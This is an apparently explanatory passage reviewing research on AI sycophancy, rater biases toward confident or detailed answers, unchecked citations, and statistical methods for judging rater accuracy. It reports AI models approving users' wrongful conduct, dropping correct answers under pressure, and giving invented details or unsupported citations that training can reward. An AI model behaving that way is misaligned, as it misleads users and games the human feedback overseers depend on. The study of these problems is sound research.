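Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to an AI that approves of what they have done. They first measured how common such approval was across 11 models, all since superseded. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, and approved in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where voters had decided that the person asking was in the wrong.

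Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the same forum. Each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

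Afterwards everyone rated the response and said how right they thought they had been. The table shows how much approval changed the average answer compared with disapproval, on scales that go up to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
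| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the adviser that had made them less willing to apologise. Approval raised rated quality by about 9% to 15%. A rough calculation from the published confidence interval for the live chats implies that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had received approval would give the higher quality rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. If preference labels favoured approval at that rate, the formula in the first section implies that training at β = 5 would raise the share of approving answers from 50% to about 86%.

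The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they may overstate the reward for flattery if people were mainly reacting against harshness. The researchers did find that people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chats, they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The chatbot took its assigned side whatever the participant had done, so someone who had behaved well but spent eight rounds being told otherwise had good reason to give a low rating.

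That objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the Reddit voters had agreed with the critical reply. Approval raised quality ratings there at least as much as in the live chats, so undeserved criticism can't be the whole explanation. But those participants only imagined that they had behaved badly. None of the three experiments combined a real personal stake with criticism that an outsider had judged to be deserved.

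It is also unclear how many participants noticed that the AI was taking their side. After the experiments, they wrote a few sentences about their impression of it. The preprint reports that 7% of these reflections described the approving AI as objective, unbiased or neutral, compared with 8% for the disapproving AI, not a significant difference. If people had widely recognised the approval as flattery, we might expect them to call that AI objective less often than the disapproving one.

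This is weak evidence, however, because nobody asked participants whether the AI was objective. GPT-4o searched their reflections for remarks that it was, and more than nine in ten contained none. That majority would include both participants who found the AI biased and those who never thought about it. In the second experiment, the researchers did ask, and approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

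General suspicion of AI didn't make people less susceptible to approval. When the researchers attributed the same replies to an AI instead of a person, participants rated the quality 0.64 points lower, but approval affected their beliefs about the dispute just as strongly.

### More flattery without more approval

Naveed and Fain supplied the missing middle condition by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no instructions about how to treat the user. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy first and to disagree when appropriate, while remaining respectful. Of the two sycophantic versions, the soft one gave gentle criticism and the hard one put agreement ahead of the facts.

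They first checked that the instructions worked. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with no user pressing for an answer, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. They then used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and had a simulated user keep arguing for an incorrect answer. At the end, the objective version had 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline 59.6%, the soft version 44.7% and the hard version 8.7%. The instructions barely changed the model's accuracy on general knowledge, but they greatly changed how often it kept a correct answer under pressure.

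In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and users trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

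Extra flattery brought no detectable benefit. After statistical adjustment, the hard version scored 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 below it for satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage. The baseline also already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in separate tests, so there may have been little to gain by agreeing more.

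These results don't show that users preferred false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy figures came from different conversations, in which no real user took part. The instructions also changed agreement and tone together, so users may have disliked being told they were wrong or just the way the objective version said it. People became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. That could be useful, but we can't tell whether they had been too confident before.

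The second study more closely resembled a student getting feedback on an essay. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then asked their version for feedback at least twice before revising. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 and was not shown which version had given the advice.

Emails improved by 0.30 points on average, with no significant difference in final quality between the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their emails weren't detectably better. The results are still compatible with the objective version beating the baseline by up to 0.18 points, more than half the average improvement. The emails were also simple, and even a flattering assistant can point out a missing order number. A difficult essay with a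 serious flaw in its argument would better test whether flattery holds writers back.

Naveed and Fain report satisfaction ratings only for the policy discussions, so their results don't show whether people rated blunt feedback on their own writing as harshly as blunt disagreement with their opinions.

### Five levels of support

If users never noticed flattery, their trust would be unlikely to fall as it became more obvious. But it did fall in the experiments by Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to conflicts at work or in private life, at five levels of support for the user:

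| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or challenges it |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it politely and within limits |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies it |

About a thousand people read a series of conflicts, each with a reply at one of these levels. They rated their agreement with six statements about the reply, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", and the average of the six ratings was the score for perceived sycophancy. The score rose with the intended level. The largest increase came between the affirmative and sycophantic replies, so people could tell polite support from flattery.

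Ratings of trust and competence were highest for the neutral or affirmative replies and fell once replies became sycophantic. Warmth ratings usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in conflicts over personal relationships they rose again for the most effusive replies. Someone who has been hurt by a friend may want support more than analysis.

These results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted the approving AI more. Both findings could be right if trust rises and then falls as support increases. For example, if the five levels had hypothetical trust ratings of 4.0, 4.8, 5.0, 4.5 and 4.2, a researcher who compared only critical and sycophantic replies would find that flattery raised trust by half a point. That experiment would omit the polite, affirmative reply, which would have scored higher than both. A peak in the middle would also explain why Naveed and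 Fain's objective version lost approval while their sycophantic versions gained none.

Yu and Rau's questions could also explain some of the difference. Their participants had to consider whether the AI was siding with them just to please them, which may have lowered their trust in the most flattering replies. They also saw several replies and could compare them. Ordinary users get neither the question nor the comparison, and neither did the people in the live chats about real conflicts. The personality studies showed the same contrast, as people recognised that a sketch was generic once a researcher asked whether it was unique to them.

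Participants also had less at stake, because Yu and Rau supplied the conflicts. A reader can easily see when an AI is glorifying someone else's side of an argument, but this is probably harder when the argument is their own and they already think they were right. One of the six statements measures only whether the reply matched the participant's point of view, so a reply could get a higher sycophancy score just for agreeing with someone who was right.

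None of these studies measured both whether people noticed flattery of their own work or conduct and whether those same people liked it. A researcher could have people submit a real draft, give half of them deserved praise and half undeserved, ask how satisfied they were, and only then ask how flattering the feedback had been. People who rated undeserved praise highly and then called it excessive would have noticed the flattery and liked it anyway. Those who rated it highly and called it fair had probably missed the flattery. A developer would need different remedies for the two groups, because teaching people to spot flattery won't change the ratings of those who already spot it and enjoy it.

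### What deserved encouragement is worth

In the earlier evidence, outsiders showed no clear preference between flattering and neutral answers, while the people in these experiments often rewarded support for themselves. Developers would be wrong to respond by removing all praise. Yu and Rau's participants trusted moderately supportive replies more than critical ones, and people are less likely to act on a comment they distrust. Writers also learn from praise what to keep when they revise.

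Praise can only help a writer judge a draft if it depends on the draft's quality. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and a chatbot praises 90% of the good ones and 85% of the weak ones. A writer who receives praise can be only about 51% sure that the draft is good. If the chatbot instead praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones, the writer can be 80% sure. The second chatbot's praise is more useful, though it will disappoint more people and may well get lower ratings as a result.

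A friendly tone doesn't have the same problem. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, making the reply warmer and more human had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or were willing to apologise, and little effect on how they rated the AI. Approval of what they had done changed their minds. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they owe a friend an apology, though these experiments suggest that many people would still rate a chatbot higher if it told them they didn't.

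## Claims that look checkable but go unchecked

Raters told to prefer comments with names, numbers and quotations, as a remedy for vague feedback, would also reward invented details, such as the praise for a reactor cost figure that the student never gave.

### When invention pays

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question either vaguely or with a made-up detail. Raters catch the invention with probability c, and then they pick the vague answer. When they don't catch it, they pick the detailed answer with probability q. The invented detail therefore wins

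(1 − c) × q

of its comparisons. That is more than half, so training favours invention, unless c is greater than 1 − 1/(2q).

The more raters favor detailed answers, the larger the share of invented details they must catch to keep them out of AI outputs. If raters pick the detailed answer 60% of the time, they must catch at least 17% of invented details. If a developer persuades them to value detail more, so that they pick it 85% of the time, they must catch at least 41%.

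Raters are more likely to favour honesty when the chatbot could have given a true detail instead of an invented one. Those who miss the invention have no reason to prefer either answer, and those who catch it pick the true one. If raters catch a share c of inventions, the true detail wins (1 + c)/2 of the time. Even if they catch only one in ten, it wins 55% of the time, and training can amplify that preference for honesty. The risk of rewarding invention is therefore greatest when the chatbot has no true detail to offer, as with the televisions whose panel type the product table didn't list. "The panel type isn't specified" is honest and checkable, but a rater who counts details will probably mark it down.

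A good reason to want specific claims is that, unlike vague remarks, they can be refuted if they are false, but someone still has to check them.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters catch factual errors and whether a confident tone makes them miss more. The chatbots used are out of date, but the experiment is still informative about the raters.

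The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own standards. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Using separate groups mattered because people who had just checked for the errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

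Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed many factual ones, the analysis would understate how much raters care about accuracy when they know something is wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave five chatbots hidden instructions about style. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". As before, one group scored overall quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the results for factual errors, excluding refusals.

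| Instructed style | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong | Most errors the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. The true catch rates are probably lower, because this calculation is accurate only if the researchers were right and every error the crowd marked was real.

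The crowd judged the cautious answers least accurate, while the researchers found the fewest errors in them. Hosking and colleagues noticed that these answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd apparently took the answers' hesitant tone as a sign of error.

The researchers' figures come from small samples. Their percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious style, 12 out of 59 with no instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive style, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see which answers sounded assertive, so they may have examined those more strictly. These weaknesses are much less likely to explain the errors that the crowd missed. Even the low end of the confidence interval for 12 out of 59 is an error rate of about 12%, nearly three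 times what the crowd reported. The error rate the crowd reported also fell by more than two-thirds between the cautious and assertive styles, while the researchers' labels show no such fall.

The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the pay, few seem to have had time. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That included reading the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article, reading both answers and checking each one for seven kinds of error. In the first experiment the researchers also kept only the most common label for each answer, and they describe the second set-up as similar, so a lone worker who looked something up and found a mistake would have been outvoted.

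### Why a correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret

Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is hard to determine. Raters may reward confidence for its own sake, but a good answer may also sound more assertive because it is good. A chatbot that knows the subject will tend to be both useful and direct, which would produce a correlation even if raters ignored tone.

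If the correlation includes refusals, they would account for some of it, because an answer that declines to help is both timid and useless. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Comparing the instructed styles gives better evidence because the researchers changed the style deliberately. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But the instructions also changed the content. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one chatbot said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which is a good reason for a rater to mark the answer down.

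A cleaner test would keep the claims the same and change only how confidently they are worded, so that one recipe reads "add 500 grams of sloes" and the other "I think you add about 500 grams of sloes". Any difference in scores would then come from the tone. Half the recipes should contain a wrong quantity, to show whether raters also miss more mistakes when the wording is confident.

### Citations that don't support the claim

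A citation makes a claim look especially easy to check because it points the reader to a source. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four AI search engines on 1,450 questions each. Trained crowd workers first rated how fluent and helpful each answer seemed, then opened the pages it cited.

The audit measured citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. An engine can raise recall by citing more pages, but its precision falls if many of those pages are irrelevant. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%, while workers rated the answers 4.50 out of 5 for helpfulness.

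| Search engine | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Helpfulness and precision had a correlation of −0.96, but the calculation uses only four engines, whose helpfulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The researchers also offer an explanation that doesn't fault the workers' judgment. Engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced accurate sentences about biological evolution, which workers rightly found unhelpful.

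The audit shows that a helpfulness rating reveals little about whether citations support an answer. YouChat had the highest rating, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. This doesn't mean that people like bad citations. The same workers could judge support reasonably well once the task sent them to the sources. Pairs of workers agreed on more than 82% of those judgements, and a full evaluation took about four minutes per answer. Their judgements didn't measure truth, however, because a cited page can be wrong and an uncited sentence can be right.

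*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on preferences. Visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes and added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better.

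For about 800 conversations, a language model then read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A lead of one standard unit in either kind raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on which answer users preferred.

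These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more material, and users may have been voting for that. The "irrelevant" label is broad enough to include pages on a neighbouring topic and claims that go slightly beyond the page's content, which even a careful reader might accept. Comparing votes for two copies of an answer, one with irrelevant citations added, would show whether the citations themselves win votes.

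Users may favour concrete detail even without citations. In a second comparison, Miroyan and colleagues tested a chatbot with and without web search, hiding the search version's citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the search version when they wanted a fact. The researchers attribute this to its precise dates, names and statistics. That preference is sensible if the details were right, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether users knew that they were.

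### How often people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly decided whether a participant's answers had zero, one or five citations, and whether those citations were relevant or taken from someone else's question. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations.

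That is well below the 17% needed in the earlier calculation, and it overstates how much real checking happens. Someone who glances at a source's address can notice that it is about the wrong subject, but can't tell whether the page supports the claim.

Other settings give similar or lower figures. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, about 12% of the time, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is very small, and students might have known the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Ordinary searchers check even less. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1%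 of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in it. However, most of those people only wanted an answer and were not paid to judge it.

Checking is also slow. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found a median of 10 to 12 citations per English answer in all three products it covered. At one minute per cited page, a rater would need at least 20 minutes to check two such answers. Hosking's workers typically spent three minutes or less on a pair.

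### What changes when they do

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised it more. The benefit of random citations seems to disappear when people check them. Answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

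Checking may not have caused the lower trust. People who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so they might have given it a low rating anyway. Participants also checked only 193 answers, including those with relevant citations. Requiring a random half of participants to look at the sources would separate the effect of checking from the doubt that prompts it.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a much larger experiment, showed AI answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people in the United States. Reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, but people who reported more trust spent less time evaluating what they read.

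The two experiments had different results on whether bad references are less convincing than good ones, possibly because they used different kinds of bad reference. In the smaller experiment, the web address often belonged to an unrelated question, so hovering over it could reveal the mismatch. An invented link on the right topic can look fine until someone clicks it.

In experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made participants less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that those participants clicked on sources only 22–28% of the time and that the researchers had vetted the sources, so some of the benefit may have come from how credible the sources looked. A chatbot trained to please raters could make its sources look credible without finding a page that supports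 its claim. Interfaces that tie each claim to its evidence may do better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), one such interface made correct claims about data seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate.

### What reading alone can settle

How much a rater has to look up depends on the question. Suppose a chatbot writes, "In a trial of 400 adults, the drug cut heart attacks by 30%, so older patients should take it."

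| What the rater wants to know | What the rater needs |
|---|---|
| Does the answer commit to anything? | The text |
| Does it contradict itself or repeat itself? | The text |
| Did the trial take place, and did it report 30%? | The source |
| Did any older patients take part? | The source |
| Is the trial strong enough to justify the advice? | Expertise |

A rater can answer the first two questions in seconds, but nothing in the sentence helps answer the next two. Raters can usually check comments on a student's essay against the essay itself. Facts about the outside world are harder to check, so a rule that rewards detail is riskier for general questions than for feedback on a text the rater has at hand.

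A rater can read the source carefully and still get the last question wrong. Suppose 10 of the 200 untreated adults had a heart attack, and 7 of the 200 treated ones did. The 30% figure is then accurate and the citation supports it, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. A rater who didn't know that would approve bad advice even after checking the claim properly.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this problem is common. In the study, 432 people read one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Some were unqualified, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and others were hedged or in the past tense. Laypeople found the unqualified claims more credible than most scientists did, and thought they applied to more people. There was no answer key, so the scientists weren't necessarily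 right about every claim. But an unqualified sentence leaves out who took part in the study and how large the effect was, and a scientist is more likely to notice the omission.

Replacing lay raters with an AI judge might make this worse. Peters and colleagues gave the same claims to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, and both rated the unqualified claims as even more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople had.

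## Measuring rater accuracy without an answer key

Most rating projects, including the study by Peters and colleagues, have no answer key, so a developer can collect a million vagueness labels without knowing whether any particular one is correct.

Researchers can measure rater accuracy without an answer key in four main ways. They can plant texts with known correct labels, estimate each rater's accuracy from who agrees with whom, score raters by how well their reports predict other people's, or verify a small random sample. These methods differ most in what happens when all the raters make the same mistake.

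### Answers to the wrong question

One easy way to plant a test item is to pair a question with an answer written for a different one. Hosking and colleagues did this to check whether their crowd workers were paying attention. They showed workers two outputs from the same chatbot, one written for the given input and one written for a different input. Workers scored the mismatched output lower over 97% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7, compared with 1.68 for Rater A in the first section.

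So the workers did read the texts, but they may not have needed to read much, because a description of the wrong product is usually obvious from its first line. Vague answers stay on topic, so a rater has to notice that something is missing. A worker with a d′ of 2.7 for mismatches could have a d′ of only 0.5 for subtle vagueness, and would then correctly identify the vaguer of two texts 64% of the time.

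Moving a vague comment from one essay to another doesn't make it wrong. "A thoughtful, well-organised piece with a strong voice" would fit both, so a rater who saw no problem would be correct. Only specific comments stop fitting when moved, so a rater could catch every mismatch and still never notice a vague comment.

The workers' error labels show another limit. Workers reported more factual errors and contradictions in the mismatched outputs, though not more repetition or refusals. Yet whether a text contains a factual error or contradicts itself doesn't depend on which question it appears under, and the instructions told workers to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judged each type of error. A rater who labels a mismatched answer "vague" may likewise mean only that it is bad. A planted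 item for vagueness should therefore be good in every other respect, which is the aim of matched pairs.

Swapping can also test the text instead of the rater. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Weixin Liang (2026) compared AI reviews of scientific papers with human ones. A language model extracted the comments from each review and matched those that made the same point. People checked the extraction on 639 reviews and the matching on 12,035 pairs of comments, and found both highly accurate. Liang then shuffled the AI reviews between papers. Generic comments should match human reviews of the wrong paper about as often as those of the right one, while specific comments should stop matching. Liang concluded that the AI could write feedback that wasn't generic.

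That conclusion applies to the reviews as a whole, and a single review can mix generic and specific comments. Suppose 30% of an AI's comments match a human comment on the right paper, and 10% still match after shuffling. About a third of the original matches would then come from remarks common enough to fit other papers. Shuffling also can't show whether the comments with no match on the right paper are generic, original or invented.

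A variation on shuffling could provide an answer key for individual comments. A researcher could show people one comment and two essays on nuclear power, and ask which essay the comment was written about. The researcher knows the true pairing, so scoring the answers requires no judgment. The comment is generic if people choose correctly about half the time, and specific if they nearly always do. The researcher could then use these comments to test raters. However, a comment that praises a reactor cost figure found in neither essay would look generic in this test, so someone would still have to remove comments with fabricated details.

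### Estimating accuracy from who agrees with whom

Planted items have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the real fault is subtle. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that needs no planted items. It treats each text's true label as unknown and estimates it together with every rater's error rates.

The model assumes that a share π of the texts are vague. Rater j flags a vague text with probability hⱼ (the hit rate) and a specific text with probability fⱼ (the false-alarm rate). Once you know whether a text is vague, one rater's label tells you nothing more about another's. Given everyone's labels, the odds that a text is vague are then

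π/(1 − π) × (one factor for each rater),

where the factor is hⱼ/fⱼ if rater j flagged the text and (1 − hⱼ)/(1 − fⱼ) if not.

Nobody knows π, h or f at the start, so the procedure alternates between two kinds of estimate:

1. Give each text a starting probability of being vague, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional answers. A text with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a vague text and 0.3 of a specific one. Calculate π and each rater's h and f from these counts.
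3. Use the odds formula to update the probability for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Once the procedure converges, it can weight raters by their accuracy. Suppose half the texts are vague and three raters, A, B and C, are right 80%, 80% and 70% of the time on both kinds. If A and C flag a text as vague but B doesn't, the odds that it is vague are 4 × (7/3) × (1/4), or 7 to 3, so the probability is 70%. If A and B flag it but C doesn't, the probability is 87%, though a majority vote would treat both cases the same.

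### A worked example with three raters

When the two kinds of text are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, you can find the accuracies by hand. Write a for a rater's accuracy and let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a perfect rater. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + c₁c₂)/2.

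Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two raters' c values.

| Pair | Agreement | Product of the c values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 68% | 0.36 |
| A and C | 62% | 0.24 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

To isolate A, multiply the two products that include A and divide by the one that doesn't:

c² = 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36, so c = 0.6 and A is right 80% of the time.

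The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. You need at least three raters, because two give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. As with alpha, you also have to assume that the raters do better than chance.

The estimates are sensitive to sampling error. With 100 texts, the observed agreement rates could easily be 64%, 66% and 60%. The same formula would then give 83% for A, 71% for B and 74% for C, placing B below C even though B is 10 points more accurate.

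Some texts are also harder to judge than others. If every rater is right on 95% of easy texts and 65% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each, the true average is 80%. But the formula would estimate 84%, because the raters tend to make mistakes on the same texts. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) address this by letting a rater's accuracy depend on features of the item. They then give higher scores to raters whose labels are harder to predict from everyone else's.

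One test of the method used medical data and added artificial raters who each flipped the true label with a fixed probability. Scores were highest for raters who flipped half their labels and fell again for those who flipped nearly all of them. A rater who is always wrong is predictable, and a researcher who recognises this can reverse the labels. However, the artificial raters flipped their labels independently, so the experiment didn't test what happens when raters are all drawn to the same irrelevant feature.

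### Three raters who judge only tone

Now suppose the same three raters respond only to whether a comment sounds warm, labelling warm comments specific and cool ones vague. A and B recognise warmth correctly 80% of the time, and C 70%. Half the comments are warm, and warmth is unrelated to specificity. With 200 comments, A's expected results are as follows.

| Comments | Number | A labels them specific | A is right about specificity |
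|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and specific | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Warm and vague | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Cool and specific | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Cool and vague | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A, B and C are each right about specificity 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But A and B agree on 68% of comments, and C agrees with each of them on 62%, as before. The formula therefore gives the same accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70%, which are correct for warmth but not for specificity. The method recovers whatever hidden class the raters' labels have in common, and the researcher only assumes that this class is specificity.

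Collecting more labels won't reveal that raters are judging tone instead of specific content. With a fourth rater, a researcher can check whether the six pairwise agreement rates fit a single hidden class, but they will fit perfectly even if that class is tone.

The method can also underrate the only accurate rater. Suppose A and B judge tone, but C judges specificity and is right 90% of the time. C's labels are then unrelated to theirs, so C agrees with each of them half the time. The formula gives c = 0 for C, and a developer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that C was guessing.

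Researchers can test whether raters mistake a warm tone for specific content by changing the tone of some comments without changing their content. Raters who judge specificity should label the warm and cool versions alike, apart from random error. Raters who respond to tone might instead call 80% of the warm versions specific and only 20% of the cool ones. This test would miss raters who respond to length or formatting, unless the researcher also thought to vary those.

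### Scoring a report by how well it predicts another

Dawid and Skene's method estimates accuracy after raters have submitted their labels. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to encourage accuracy by paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same item.

Suppose that half of all texts are specific and two raters are each right 80% of the time. If one rater thinks a text is specific, there is a 68% chance that the other will call it specific. The payment scheme uses the first rater's report to forecast the second's, then scores the forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the second rater's actual report. An honest report of "specific" earns ln(0.68), or −0.39, when the raters agree and ln(0.32), or −1.14, when they don't, for an average of −0.63. If the first rater thinks the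 text is specific but reports that it is vague, the scheme forecasts only a 32% chance that the second will call it specific, and the average drops to −0.90.

A rater therefore earns the most by reporting honestly, provided that the other rater is also honest and careful. The scheme's designer also needs figures that describe how the reports are related, such as the 68% in this example. These can be worked out for two labels but not for written comments, because there are far too many possible comments to count how often each pair occurs together.

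Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get these probabilities from a language model. Such a model assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, so multiplying the probabilities gives one for an entire text. The researchers put one review of a paper into the prompt and calculated how probable the language model then found a second person's review of the same paper. The first review's score is

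log P(second review | first review).

The effect on vague text is easier to see if you subtract log P(second review), which is the same whatever the first review says. The remainder measures how much the first review improved the prediction of the second. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of all reviews ask for more experiments, and 62% do so when another review of the same paper has. The request then scores about 0.001 on average. Suppose that only 2% of reviews mention a gap in a proof, but 30% do when another review has. Pointing out a gap then scores about 0.58 on average. A remark that would fit any paper adds almost nothing to the prediction, so the score works something like the transfer test, but nobody has to judge specificity.

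But this scoring method only rewards reviewers for noticing what others also notice. In the invented example, a reviewer who mentions a gap when the other review doesn't gets ln(0.70/0.98), or −0.34, whether the gap is real or made up. This discourages fabrication, but it also penalises reviewers for pointing out real gaps that everyone else missed, which are among the most valuable comments they can make.

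### Human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews

One of the paper's examples compares two reviews of the same submission. GPT-4 wrote that "the experiments could be expanded to provide a more comprehensive evaluation". The human reviewer wasn't convinced that the results mattered. The reviewer said researchers already knew how to learn the functions in question, and named a textbook exercise as evidence. Someone could look up that exercise and check whether the reviewer was right.

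Lu and colleagues tested their score on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and on nearly 200,000 restaurant reviews. They first made reviews worse on purpose by swapping in a review of a different paper or restaurant, or by deleting every other sentence or every other judgement. Average scores fell in every test. The swapped reviews were also much easier to detect from their text than from their numerical ratings alone.

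Next they replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one version of the score, they also gave the paper's abstract to the language model making the prediction, so that a review that merely repeated the abstract would add nothing. The table shows the average drop in the score when an AI review replaced a human one. The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did.

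| Score | AI reviewer | Average drop | Standard deviation of the drop | How often the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| Without the abstract | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| With the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| With the abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

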